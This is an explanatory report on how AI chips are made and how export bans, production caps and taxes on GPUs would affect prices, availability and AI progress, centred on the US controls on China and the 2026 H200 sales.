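# Restricting the Supply of GPUs: Effects on Chip Prices, Availability and AI Progress

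## How AI chips are made and sold, and where a restriction can act

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. GPUs began as hardware for video games. Since about 2012 researchers have also used them to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a leading AI model now takes thousands of them working together in a data centre. People often use "GPU" loosely to include other chips that do the same work, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and this wider sense is more useful for questions about supply. "Compute" usually means the amount of calculation that the chips provide.

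AI developers cannot do without these chips, and only a few companies can make them, so many people have proposed restricting the chips to slow AI or hold back particular countries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy. Because chips are physical objects, a government can count them, keep them from a buyer and detect the large, power-hungry buildings that house them. Their supply chain also depends on a handful of firms.

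The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. Whether such restrictions slow AI progress depends on whether the world makes fewer chips or the same chips go to other buyers, on how prices change, and on how much AI research depends on compute.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers in grids (matrices), and running it consists mostly of multiplying those grids. Each number in the result depends only on one row and one column of the inputs, so thousands of small calculating units can work at the same time. This is why GPUs do the job more efficiently than general-purpose processors, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, added special circuits for this operation in 2017. In one tick of the chip's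 clock, each circuit multiplied two four-by-four grids and added a third, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps.

In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusts the model's numbers until it performs well. Researchers also use chips for experimental compute, which means smaller runs that test which methods work before they commit to a big one. After training, the developer runs many copies of the model to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Inference may take up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

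Developers can use largely the same chips for training, research and serving users. A developer with too few chips therefore has to choose what to cut, and it might cut service to users before research. A legal limit on the size of training runs, by contrast, restricts only training and leaves the chips free for other work.

Chips also improve quickly, so simply counting them is misleading. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that speed on 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. Analysts often convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) with the same processing power. Memory size and speed improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Processors sit idle when data reaches them too slowly, which is one reason fast memory has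 become a valuable part of the product.

### From design to data centre

Production starts with a design. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design chips for sale. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design chips mainly for their own data centres, with help from the chip companies Broadcom and Marvell. None of these firms owns the factories that make its AI chips.

Almost all AI chip designers rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. IFP estimates that TSMC has almost 90% of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes. Nvidia's H200 and its successor, Blackwell, use TSMC's 4nm process, while Nvidia's newer Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 use 3nm. The two generations share 85 to 90% of their tools,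 so TSMC can shift equipment between them, and when capacity is short, making more of one chip means making fewer of another. Apple and Qualcomm need the same lines for phone chips.

Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the processor: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. SK hynix and Micron together have close to 80% of the market. HBM is made by stacking DRAM dies, often eight or twelve to a stack. The makers etch vertical channels through the dies and fill them with copper to carry data up and down the stack. An H200 needs six stacks.

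Advanced packaging then joins the processor and its memory into one finished chip. Almost all leading American designs depend on TSMC's version of this step, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

A finished chip needs all of these inputs, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. Suppose that the industry can obtain W wafers, M memory stacks and P units of packaging capacity in a year, and that one chip takes w, m and p of them. Then

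chips per year = min(W/w, M/m, P/p)

If there are wafers and packaging for two million chips but memory for one million, only one million chips can be made. Restricting an input that is in surplus therefore doesn't reduce output until it cuts supply enough to make that input the scarce one.

Chipmakers can vary the amount of memory in each AI chip a little. SK hynix told investors in October 2026 that some customers were choosing HBM with fewer layers to build more AI chips from the memory they could get, according to 董 (2026) in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Each chip then generally has less memory than its designers first planned.

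Manufacturers mount the finished chips in servers, which data-centre operators install in buildings that need cooling and a great deal of electricity. The chips can't be used without a powered building. According to the transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), TSMC has sent its own staff to check on construction and power supply at American data centres before it expands its factories, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the feedback good.

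The biggest buyers are the large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They use some of the chips themselves and rent out the rest. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, hyperscalers paid $60.1 billion, or 56%, of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses, whose spending had almost tripled in a year. Among AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from cloud companies, while Meta and xAI buy chips and run their own data centres.

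IFP estimates that roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. This measures where the hardware is located rather than who uses it, since companies can rent chips located in other countries.

### The installed stock and yearly production

The installed stock is all the AI chips now working in data centres, and yearly production is what factories add to it. A limit on production slows the growth of the stock but leaves existing chips running, and AI chips stay useful for a long time. Nvidia said in early 2026 that cloud companies had rented out much of their supply of its six-year-old Ampere products, and Google reported that eight-year-old TPUs were fully used.

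Chips already in use can become more valuable even as sales of new chips from the same generation fall. Recorded sales of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, fell from 791,000 chips in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers moved on to Blackwell. Yet during 2025 the median price of renting an H200 on demand rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour, according to IFP.

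A production limit has a larger effect on the total stock of chips when production is growing faster. Suppose output doubles every year and no chips wear out. Each year's output then roughly equals everything made in all previous years, so halving one year's output leaves the stock a quarter smaller at the end of that year than it would have been. If output is flat instead and each chip lasts five years, the same halving leaves it only a tenth smaller. The real market looks more like the first case. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October 2026, although revenue is a rough guide to quantity because prices and the mix of chips also change.

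Sellers can ship unsold chips at once, without new wafers or memory, so a large inventory can reduce the effect of a restriction on production in its first months. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in inventory in late 2025 and made some 250,000 more by early March 2026.

### Why output can hardly rise within a year

Making a GPU takes about three months, but building a factory to make GPUs takes three to five years, according to figures collected by the research group AI Impacts (2023). The supply of chips is therefore inelastic in the short run. Within a single year, the elasticity of supply for AI chips (the percentage by which the quantity on offer changes when the price changes by 1%) is close to zero.

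Sales can double in a year because of investments that companies made well before, as happened with the chips of 2026. But if a buyer offers more money in January, the world's factories cannot make many more chips by December. According to IFP, some of TSMC's customers were reportedly offering double the regular price for wafers. With the production lines already full, such an offer mostly gets the buyer served ahead of other customers.

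In November 2025 Wei said demand for TSMC's 3nm wafers was about three times the available capacity. 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026) reports that he told investors in October 2026 that the gap between supply and demand for AI chips was still large. TSMC is building more 3nm factories, but the first won't start production until 2027, and the company described the supply of factory equipment as tight. For now it is converting 5nm tools to 3nm work and trying to get more wafers out of its existing lines.

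Memory looks even tighter. In December 2025 Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand. By October 2026 SK hynix was calling its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). That claim includes volumes still under negotiation, and signed long-term contracts cover only a little over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK hynix's head of HBM sales, quoted in The Tribune's *SK hynix sells out AI memory chips through 2029*, said customers had requested more than twice what the company could supply. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because the newest manufacturing processes are difficult and new plants take a long time to build.

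The firmest evidence on packaging is older. TSMC could not give Google all the CoWoS capacity it asked for in late 2025, and Nvidia confirmed that capacity was oversubscribed through at least mid-2026. Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS output for the year, and has since turned to other firms as well. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports an agreement worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and further investment in the billions at another, SPIL. These deals suggest that packaging was still a constraint in November 2026, though money may ease it sooner than the memory shortage.

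Most of these statements come from companies that benefit when buyers feel they must commit early, and IFP was arguing that chips for China come at the expense of American customers, an argument that depends on chips being scarce. Still, buyers are acting as if the shortage is real. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters of 2026, and that the company attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Nvidia also said in November that demand still exceeded supply.

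AI companies can get more chips within a year by taking capacity from other products. Nvidia reportedly planned to cut production of some gaming GPUs by 30 to 40% to free memory for AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures IFP uses, expected AI to take about 60% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. As AI's share grows, there is less capacity left to take from phones and games.

### Where a restriction can act

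A government, or several governments acting together, could step in at any point along this chain.

- Factory equipment: a ban on selling the machines that chip factories need. Very few firms make some of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and the Korean firm Hanmi has a near-monopoly on the bonding machines with which SK hynix assembles its memory stacks.
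- Chip production: a quota or a tax on wafers, HBM or packaging, at the companies that produce them.
- Sale: a licence or an entry in a register for every buyer, at home as well as abroad. An international registry of AI chips is among the ideas that Sastry and colleagues explore.
- Export: a rule that forbids or licenses sales to named countries or buyers, without limiting how many chips the industry makes.
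- Rental: limits on who may use chips in another company's data centre, often in another country. Lawyers call such use remote access.
- Data-centre building: refusal of planning permission or of a connection to the electricity grid.
- The size of a training run: a cap on the compute that a developer may use for any one model. Sastry and colleagues discuss enforcing a cap through physical limits on the networking between chips.

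The measures take effect at very different speeds. A ban on chipmaking equipment prevents companies from building or upgrading factories, but existing factories keep running, so its main effect comes years later. An export rule can stop the next shipment. A training cap could apply from the day it becomes law, without reducing the existing stock of chips.

### US controls on China, October 2022 to November 2026

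The American controls mainly restrict chip exports, equipment for Chinese factories and, most recently, chip rental. None of them caps the total number of chips TSMC may make. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls.

- October 2022: BIS requires licences for exports to China of the most capable AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.
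- October 2023: BIS tightens the rules and extends them to chips bound for third countries if they are for a company with headquarters in China, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of factory equipment.
- January 2025: The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
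- April 2025: The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it.
- August 2025: The administration agrees to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to China.
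- January 2026: BIS puts that decision into a rule, with case-by-case licences for chips up to the level of the H200.
- November 2026: BIS extends the controls to data centres abroad that rent significant compute to Chinese companies, in a rule that took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

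## Which restrictions reduce quantity, which raise prices, and for whom

A simple model of supply and demand can separate the effects of the main restrictions. It has one kind of chip and two groups of buyers: those in the target country, whom an export control tries to exclude, and those at "home", which means everyone who may still buy. For the US controls on China, "home" therefore includes buyers in Europe and Japan as well as the US. The model's numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the real market.

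At a price P, home buyers want 140 − 2P chips and buyers in the target country want 50 − P. The industry makes 100 chips whatever the price, which roughly describes a single year in which the factories are already full. The price settles where the two groups together want exactly the chips there are:

(140 − 2P) + (50 − P) = 100, so P = 30

Home buyers take 80 chips and the target country takes 20. If the price were lower, some buyers would find no chips left and offer more, and if it were higher, the seller would have unsold chips.

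### When output is fixed

Suppose the government bans exports to the target country. Only home buyers may then buy the 100 chips, and they will buy all of them only if the price falls to 20. The ban therefore moves 20 chips from the target country to home buyers and lowers the price home buyers pay, but it doesn't change world supply. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues) applies the same reasoning to lifting a ban, arguing that if supply can't expand, selling chips to China leaves fewer for customers in the United States and the rest of the world.

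The seller's revenue falls from 3,000 to 2,000. Home buyers gain 900, because they save 10 on each of the 80 chips they would have bought anyway and get another 20 chips worth a little more to them than the new price. The seller loses more than home buyers gain, and *The Economics of Export Bans* (2023), a blog post, reaches the same conclusion about Indian rice farmers and consumers. A government that bans chip exports for security reasons accepts this loss to leave the target country with fewer chips.

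If the government instead caps production at 85 chips, both groups compete for fewer chips and the price rises to 35. Home buyers get 70 chips and the target country gets 15. The target country loses a quarter of its chips and home buyers lose only an eighth, because the example assumes that buyers in the target country are more sensitive to price. If they were willing to pay more, they would lose less. The seller loses little, since 85 chips at 35 bring in 2,975 and it has 15 fewer chips to make. In this example, a chipmaker would much prefer a cap to an export ban.

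A government that wanted to ban exports without giving home buyers more compute would also have to cut production to 80 chips. Home buyers would then have as many chips as before the ban, at the same price of 30.

Now suppose the government charges a tax of 8 on every chip, wherever the buyer is. Buyers still pay 30, because at 38 they would want only 76 of the 100 chips, and the seller would have to lower the price until the rest sold. The seller keeps 22 per chip and the government collects 800 in total. AI developers have as many chips as they had without the tax.

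The seller bears the whole tax because it has already committed to making the chips and cannot earn more by withdrawing them. This holds only while the price after tax covers the cost of production. Nvidia's prices are well above that cost. Its gross margin was 75%, according to South (2026), *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder*, so a chip sold for 30 would cost about 7.5 to make.

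Some chips also get past real bans. If smugglers get 10 chips into the target country, 90 remain at home, where the price is 25. The 10 smuggled chips go to the buyers willing to pay the most, at a price of 40. A smuggler can earn the gap of 15 on each chip, less the costs and risks. Stricter enforcement widens the gap. With no smuggling, a chip would cost 20 at home, while some buyer in the target country would pay almost 50 for it.

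Prices would be the same if the government licensed the export of 10 chips. The exporting firms would then earn the price gap, as Macmillan's textbook section *Export Quotas* explains. *Economics of Export Restrictions as Applied to Industrial Raw Materials* (Fung and Korinek, 2013) adds that the government can take this money by auctioning the licences, and that for any limit on exports, some export tax would have the same effect on prices and quantities. Economists usually treat a ban as a limit of zero.

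In the example, a tax of 15 on each exported chip has the same effect as a licence for 10 chips. It raises the price in the target country by 10 and lowers the home price by 5. The 15% of revenue that the US government asked for in return for H20 licences in 2025 is a tax of this kind. Applied to the example, it would bring the home price down to 28.3 and the price in the target country up to 33.3, and exports would fall from 20 chips to 16.7. (The real H20, made for China, was less interchangeable with the chips sold at home than the example assumes.)

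### When producers can respond to the price

Over a longer period, producers make more chips when the price is higher. If they supply 70 + P chips, where P is the price, they still make 100 at a price of 30, but a 10% price rise now increases supply by 3%.

Under an export ban, the home price falls to 23.3, and at that price producers make only 93.3 chips. Of the 20 chips the target country loses, 13.3 go to home buyers and 6.7 are not made. *The Economics of Export Bans* describes the same sequence for rice. The home price drops at first, then partly recovers as producers cut output, but stays below its free-trade level. The easier it is for producers to cut output, the more an export ban reduces world supply and the less it helps home buyers.

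The tax of 8 now reduces output too. Buyers pay 32, the seller keeps 24, and producers make 94 chips, of which 76 stay at home and 18 go to the target country. Buyers therefore bear a quarter of the tax. For straight-line supply and demand,

buyers' share of the tax = s / (s + d)

where s is the number of extra chips that producers supply when the price rises by 1, and d is the number of sales lost when it rises by 1. With fixed supply, s is 0 and buyers bear nothing. Here s is 1 and d is 3. If producers had time to build or cancel whole factories, s might be 9, and buyers would bear three quarters. A tax on chips would thus have little effect on AI developers in its first year and more later, as chipmakers built less capacity than they otherwise would have.

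The production cap gives the same result as before, because producers would make more than 85 chips at a price of 35 if the law allowed it.

| Case | Home price | Target-country price | Seller receives | Chips made | Home | Target country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed supply** | | | | | | |
| No restriction | 30 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Export ban | 20 | no sales | 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
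| Production cap of 85 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| Tax of 8 on every chip | 30 | 30 | 22 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Ban with 10 chips leaking | 25 | 40 | 25 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| **Supply of 70 + P** | | | | | | |
| No restriction | 30 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Export ban | 23.3 | no sales | 23.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 0 |
| Production cap of 85 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| Tax of 8 on every chip | 32 | 32 | 24 | 94 | 76 | 18 |
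| Ban with 10 chips leaking | 26.7 | 40 | 26.7 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 10 |

A cap and a tax also have different effects when demand grows, as it is doing quickly in this market. Suppose home buyers come to want 20 more chips at every price. Under the cap, output stays at 85 and the price rises from 35 to 41.7. Under the tax, output rises from 94 to 99. Fung and Korinek make the same comparison for exports, noting that a tax lets exports grow with foreign demand, while a quota holds them fixed and pushes the price up further. So a government that wants to hold down the number of chips as demand grows would have to keep raising a tax, whereas a cap would do this automatically but push prices higher and higher.

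Growing demand can also hide the effect of an export restriction on output. China limited exports of molybdenum, a metal used to strengthen steel, from 2007, and one of its stated aims was to conserve the resource. Fung and Korinek report that production more than doubled, from about 42,000 tonnes in 2006 to 94,000 in 2011. In the model, a restriction makes output lower than it would otherwise have been, but output can still rise from one year to the next.

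### Evidence from real export restrictions

Food markets provide some of the clearest evidence that export limits raise prices abroad. Fung and Korinek cite an estimate that policies to protect domestic markets, including export restrictions, accounted for 45% of the rise in the world price of rice between 2006 and 2008. The OECD's *Impact of agricultural export restrictions on prices in importing countries* found that price effects were larger in countries that had bought more of their food from the restricting countries, and that these effects could last a long time even though the bans were temporary.

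Rice exporters, however, restricted sales to the rest of the world, whereas the American chip controls mainly exclude buyers from China. In the model, most other importing countries belong to the home market, where an export ban makes chips cheaper or easier to get. The evidence from food exports therefore helps predict chip prices in China but is of little use for countries such as Germany.

In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) compared monthly exports of controlled and uncontrolled products from 2017 to August 2024. They estimated that the controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21%, the same effect as an export tax of about 4 to 7%. The study relied on customs categories that group AI chips with many ordinary ones, and the controls did not cover older kinds of chip, so the 21% is an average over a broad class of products. Exports of the most advanced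 AI chips could have fallen far more.

### A dominant seller

In the cases so far, the price was whatever sold all the chips. But a company as large as Nvidia can choose its price, and it may earn more by selling fewer chips.

Suppose one company owns the 100 chips, charges everyone the same price and has no further costs. Without restrictions, it earns the most by selling 95 chips at 31.7 each. After an export ban, it earns the most by selling only 70 chips at 35 and leaving 30 unsold, which brings in 2,450, compared with 2,000 from selling all 100 at 20. Home buyers therefore get fewer chips at a higher price than before the ban. Buyers in the target country were more price-sensitive, and the company had kept its price down for everyone partly to keep selling to them. If the company could charge the two groups different prices, it would charge home buyers 35 with or without the ban.

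This reversal happens only if the seller has chips to spare. If both groups want twice as many chips at every price, the same company sells all 100 with or without the ban, and the ban again lowers the home price, though only from 46.7 to 45. Who bears the tax also depends on spare chips. A company holding some back would pass half of the tax on to buyers, while one already selling everything it can make would bear all of it. While the 2026 shortage lasts, the results for fixed supply should at least have the right direction, but in a glut an export ban could leave home buyers worse off.

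Fung and Korinek add a rival producer abroad, which for AI chips would be a Chinese designer such as Huawei. In their model, one company in each country decides how much to make, and only the home company exports. When the home government taxes exports, the home company makes and earns less, and the foreign company makes and earns more. The home price still falls, even though both companies have market power, because continued exports tie it to the foreign price minus the tax. A complete ban removes that tie, which is why the dominant seller in the example above could raise its home price.

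### When buyers wait instead of paying more

Nvidia says it doesn't ration chips by price. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that the company serves customers first come, first served (Liang, *Nvidia says GPU allocation follows first-come, first-served principle, not highest bidder*). According to a longer copy of the article on the forum SemiWiki, Nvidia looks at a customer's forecast and purchase order, then at whether the customer's data centre is ready, and then at the date of the order. A customer whose data centre isn't finished may have to wait longer. Huang also said that quoted prices are final and don't rise with demand.

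South reports that, according to Nvidia, its fixed-price policy gives customers predictable costs when they plan data centres worth billions. But a fixed price for one chip doesn't stop Nvidia from charging more for the next generation. Customers are clearly queuing for chips. IFP reports that in October 2025 Nvidia expected orders worth $500 billion for its Blackwell and Rubin chips over 2025 and 2026. By March 2026 Huang expected to sell at least $1 trillion worth through 2027 and said Nvidia would still fall short of demand.

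Go back to the fixed supply of 100 chips, and suppose the seller holds the price at 20. Home buyers order 100 chips and the target country orders 30, so 30 of the 130 orders have to wait. Each restriction now has a different visible effect:

- An export ban removes the target country's 30 orders. The price stays at 20, home buyers get the 100 chips they ordered, and the queue disappears.
- A production cap of 85 lengthens the queue from 30 orders to 45 and also leaves the price at 20.
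- A tax of 8, if the seller adds it to the bill, raises the buyer's price to 28. Orders fall to 106, which is still enough to sell every chip, so the seller keeps its 20 and the buyers bear the whole tax. Their compensation is a much shorter queue.

The last result is the opposite of the earlier one, in which the seller bore the whole tax. A seller whose price is below the level that balances supply and demand can raise it to pass on the tax without losing sales. Who pays a tax on chips in a shortage therefore depends on whether the seller was already charging as much as it could.

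Buyers also lose by waiting. The economist Yoram Barzel was among the first to study people who compete with time instead of money, according to *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes*. If orders keep coming in faster than the seller can fill them, the wait grows until enough buyers give up. In the example, this happens when the delay is as bad for buyers as paying another 10 per chip on top of the price of 20, for a total equivalent to 30. If they had paid the extra 10 in money, the seller would have received it, but nobody receives what buyers lose by waiting. For an AI developer, the loss might be an experiment that runs six months late, so a restriction could slow research without changing any listed price.

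A queue can also send chips to different buyers than a higher price would. If the seller filled the same fraction of every order, the home group would get 77 chips and the target country 23, instead of 80 and 20. Within the home group, Nvidia's preference for buyers with finished data centres probably favours established cloud companies over newcomers who might have paid more. Frech and Lee (1987), in *The Welfare Cost of Rationing-By-Queuing Across Markets*, estimated the losses from this kind of misallocation during the American petrol shortages of the 1970s. They noted that profit-seeking firms, not only governments with price controls, sometimes put customers "on allocation".

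### Long-term contracts and rental prices

Contracts delay price changes and spread them unevenly. Suppose domestic buyers have contracts for 60 of the 100 chips at a price of 30, and the government then caps production at 85. Only 25 chips are left for everyone else, and these sell for 35, as they would without contracts. The average price across all 85 chips is 31.5. Buyers with contracts keep paying 30 until they renew, while buyers without them, perhaps start-ups and universities, pay the full increase at once.

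An export ban has the opposite effect, lowering the price of uncommitted chips to 20 while contract holders still pay 30. If the seller has promised more chips than a cap allows it to make, some customers receive theirs late, regardless of the price in their contracts.

Buyers who cannot wait for new chips can rent them. A cloud company that bought its chips at a fixed price can still charge the market rate for renting them out, so a shortage may raise rents while the price of a new chip stays the same. Rents also change quickly. One index of rents for the B300, a Blackwell chip, fell 7% between the end of October and late November 2026, around the time of the new American rule on remote access, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. S&P Global Energy began publishing daily rental prices for four Nvidia models in late 2026, with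 separate figures for on-demand and interruptible service.

People who only use AI products may experience the shortage as usage limits. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in May that the rental price of the H100 had risen and that Anthropic had introduced stricter limits on its Claude models at peak hours. Cloud customers could pay more for a chip, while Claude users who reached the limit had to wait.

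## Where the chips go when exports are restricted

In the fixed-supply model, an export ban sends chips to other buyers without changing how many the industry makes. The H200 is a useful real-world test of this because legal sales to China started and stopped within a year. The United States allowed them in January 2026. In November, Nvidia said it had ended its shipments. That same week, BIS restricted renting chips located abroad to Chinese companies.

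### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security previously reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China with a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. A chip qualifies for this review if its "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

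A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. According to IFP, an H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and a Blackwell B200 about 4,500 trillion. Multiplying by 8 gives scores of about 15,800 and 36,000, so the H200 qualifies and the B200 doesn't. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new one for China that falls just under the limits.

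The exporter has to meet several other conditions. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips, and the Chinese customer must screen anyone who will use them remotely. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States. The exporter must also certify that:

- the exports will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal delivery times;
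- chip factories will not divert to China any capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for users in the United States.

The 50% cap gives American buyers little protection, because it is based on every H200 shipped in the United States since the chip went on sale. IFP estimates that Nvidia could export about 787,500 H200s under the cap. Most of the American purchases behind that figure happened before 2026, so Nvidia could send almost all the H200s it now makes to China for some time and stay within the limit. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January.

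The certificates deal with current supply more directly, but they cover only chips for use in the United States. A German cloud company waiting for Blackwells gets no protection from them. By IFP's reading, an American company installing chips abroad may get none either, unless those chips serve users in the United States. But the certificates cover many kinds of chips, including phone processors, gaming GPUs and server chips, because the legal definition of an advanced chip depends mostly on how it is manufactured.

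The US government also charges a 25% fee for allowing the sales, which President Trump announced in December 2025, according to JD Supra. The government collects it through an import tariff with the same performance thresholds as the export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). H200s go from Taiwan to the United States, where the tariff is due, and then to China.

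Because of this detour, an import tariff has the effect of an export tax. In the fixed-supply example, adding 25% to the price in the target country would cut exports from 20 chips to 15.4 and lower the home price from 30 to 27.7.

Jeffrey Kessler, Under Secretary at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. BIS was trying to let Nvidia sell to China without reducing the supply to American buyers, but its rule doesn't give officials a method for checking whether a particular sale would reduce that supply. IFP proposed a method in March 2026.

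### Chips that already exist

IFP distinguishes chips in stock from chips still to be made. Exporting a chip from stock deprives American buyers of it only if at least one of them would have bought it at the price offered to China. IFP found only weak public evidence of such demand for the H200.

Chinese customers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per chip. That was less than online prices in the United States, which were about $30,000 to $34,000, but more than the $17,000 to $19,000 that some American buyers could reportedly pay for an H200.

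Nvidia's large stock of unsold H200s suggests that few Americans wanted to buy the chip, at a time when customers were waiting for 3.6 million Blackwells. Yet rents for H200s already in data centres had risen. A likely explanation is that cloud companies would rather keep their old chips running and use new space and electricity for better ones.

IFP recommends that BIS ask exporters for private information, such as the prices they offer American customers and how delivery times have changed over two years. Under IFP's strict test, one willing American buyer is enough to show that exports divert chips.

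An export ban can temporarily reduce the amount of compute in use worldwide, even though it has no effect on production. If an H200 can't be exported to China and no buyer elsewhere wants it, it sits unused in a warehouse.

### Chips still to be made

For new production, IFP says that chips for China reduce American supply when three conditions hold:

1. The Chinese and American orders need at least one of the same manufacturing inputs.
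2. That input is in short supply.
3. Manufacturers would otherwise have used it to make chips for American customers.

IFP judges it highly likely that all three held for the H200 in 2026. Wafers, memory and packaging were scarce, and American customers were waiting for more chips. Microsoft said in January that demand for its cloud service still exceeded supply, and Amazon expected customers to commit to nearly all its Trainium3 chips by mid-year.

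IFP starts its estimate of the loss with memory. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3e memory, and a B200 uses eight. Both chips use the eight-layer version, so Nvidia can put the same stack in either. The 600,000 stacks needed for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s.

Each B200 is much faster than an H200, so by IFP's figures the 75,000 B200s would have about 1.7 times the processing power of the 100,000 H200s. If that is right, stopping H200 production for China would move compute to American buyers and also increase the world's total.

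The estimate rests on the assumption that memory suppliers cannot make any more HBM3e, whatever the price. It also assumes that memory is the input holding back B200 production and that every stack saved would go into a B200. IFP describes its figures as maximum trade-offs for this reason. A more general version is

B200s lost = H200s made × 6/8 × f

where f is the share of the H200s' memory that would otherwise have gone into B200s. IFP's figure is the case where f is 1. If suppliers could produce half of the memory as extra output, f would be 0.5 and 100,000 H200s would displace only 37,500 B200s. The United States would lose more processing power than China gained only if f were above about 0.59. With memory makers reporting that they had sold out for 2026, a value well above this is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

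The result would also change if another input were scarcer than memory. A B200 contains two large processor dies and an H200 contains one, so if wafer supply limited production, 100,000 H200s would displace roughly 50,000 B200s. The United States would then lose only about 14% more processing power than China gained.

Who loses chips depends on where Nvidia gets the manufacturing capacity. If it uses capacity it has already booked, it makes fewer Blackwells and Rubins, and its own customers wait. If it books more at TSMC, the loss may fall on Google, Amazon or AMD. IFP notes that Apple could lose capacity instead, in which case the loss would fall on people buying phones and computers. The world would have more AI chips than before in that case, which is another reason not to treat 75,000 as a forecast.

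This also makes the BIS certificate hard to verify, because Nvidia cannot know what TSMC or SK hynix would do with their own capacity if an order disappeared. IFP therefore suggests that BIS question those suppliers directly.

### The argument that the supply chains are separate

In *Export Controls*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, international trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues that Nvidia can make both the H200 and its newest system, Vera Rubin, in response to demand, without trading one off against the other. The two use different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory, and Howell concludes that Nvidia has no practical way to shift production between them.

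The table shows the differences, using details from IFP and CSIS.

| | H200 | B200 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 4nm | improved 4nm | 3nm |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L | CoWoS-L |
| Memory | HBM3e | HBM3e | HBM4 |

Howell is right that the finished parts are different, since an HBM3e stack cannot go into a chip designed for HBM4. IFP agrees, but argues that making parts for one chip can still take up equipment needed to make parts for another. They disagree about how easily manufacturers can move that equipment from one product to another.

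For processors, the evidence favours IFP's view. TSMC is moving shared tools from its older lines to 3nm production, and a long run of H200s would delay that move. A short run might make no difference, because TSMC plans its conversions well in advance.

Memory manufacturers can also shift production between the two generations, at least in part. IFP reports that SK hynix and Micron make the basic memory dies for HBM3e and HBM4 on the same manufacturing process, and some of the equipment for stacking them is the same too. Samsung uses a different process for its HBM4 dies, so Howell's argument fits Samsung better. (Howell names TSMC as the source of the H200's memory, but TSMC doesn't make HBM.)

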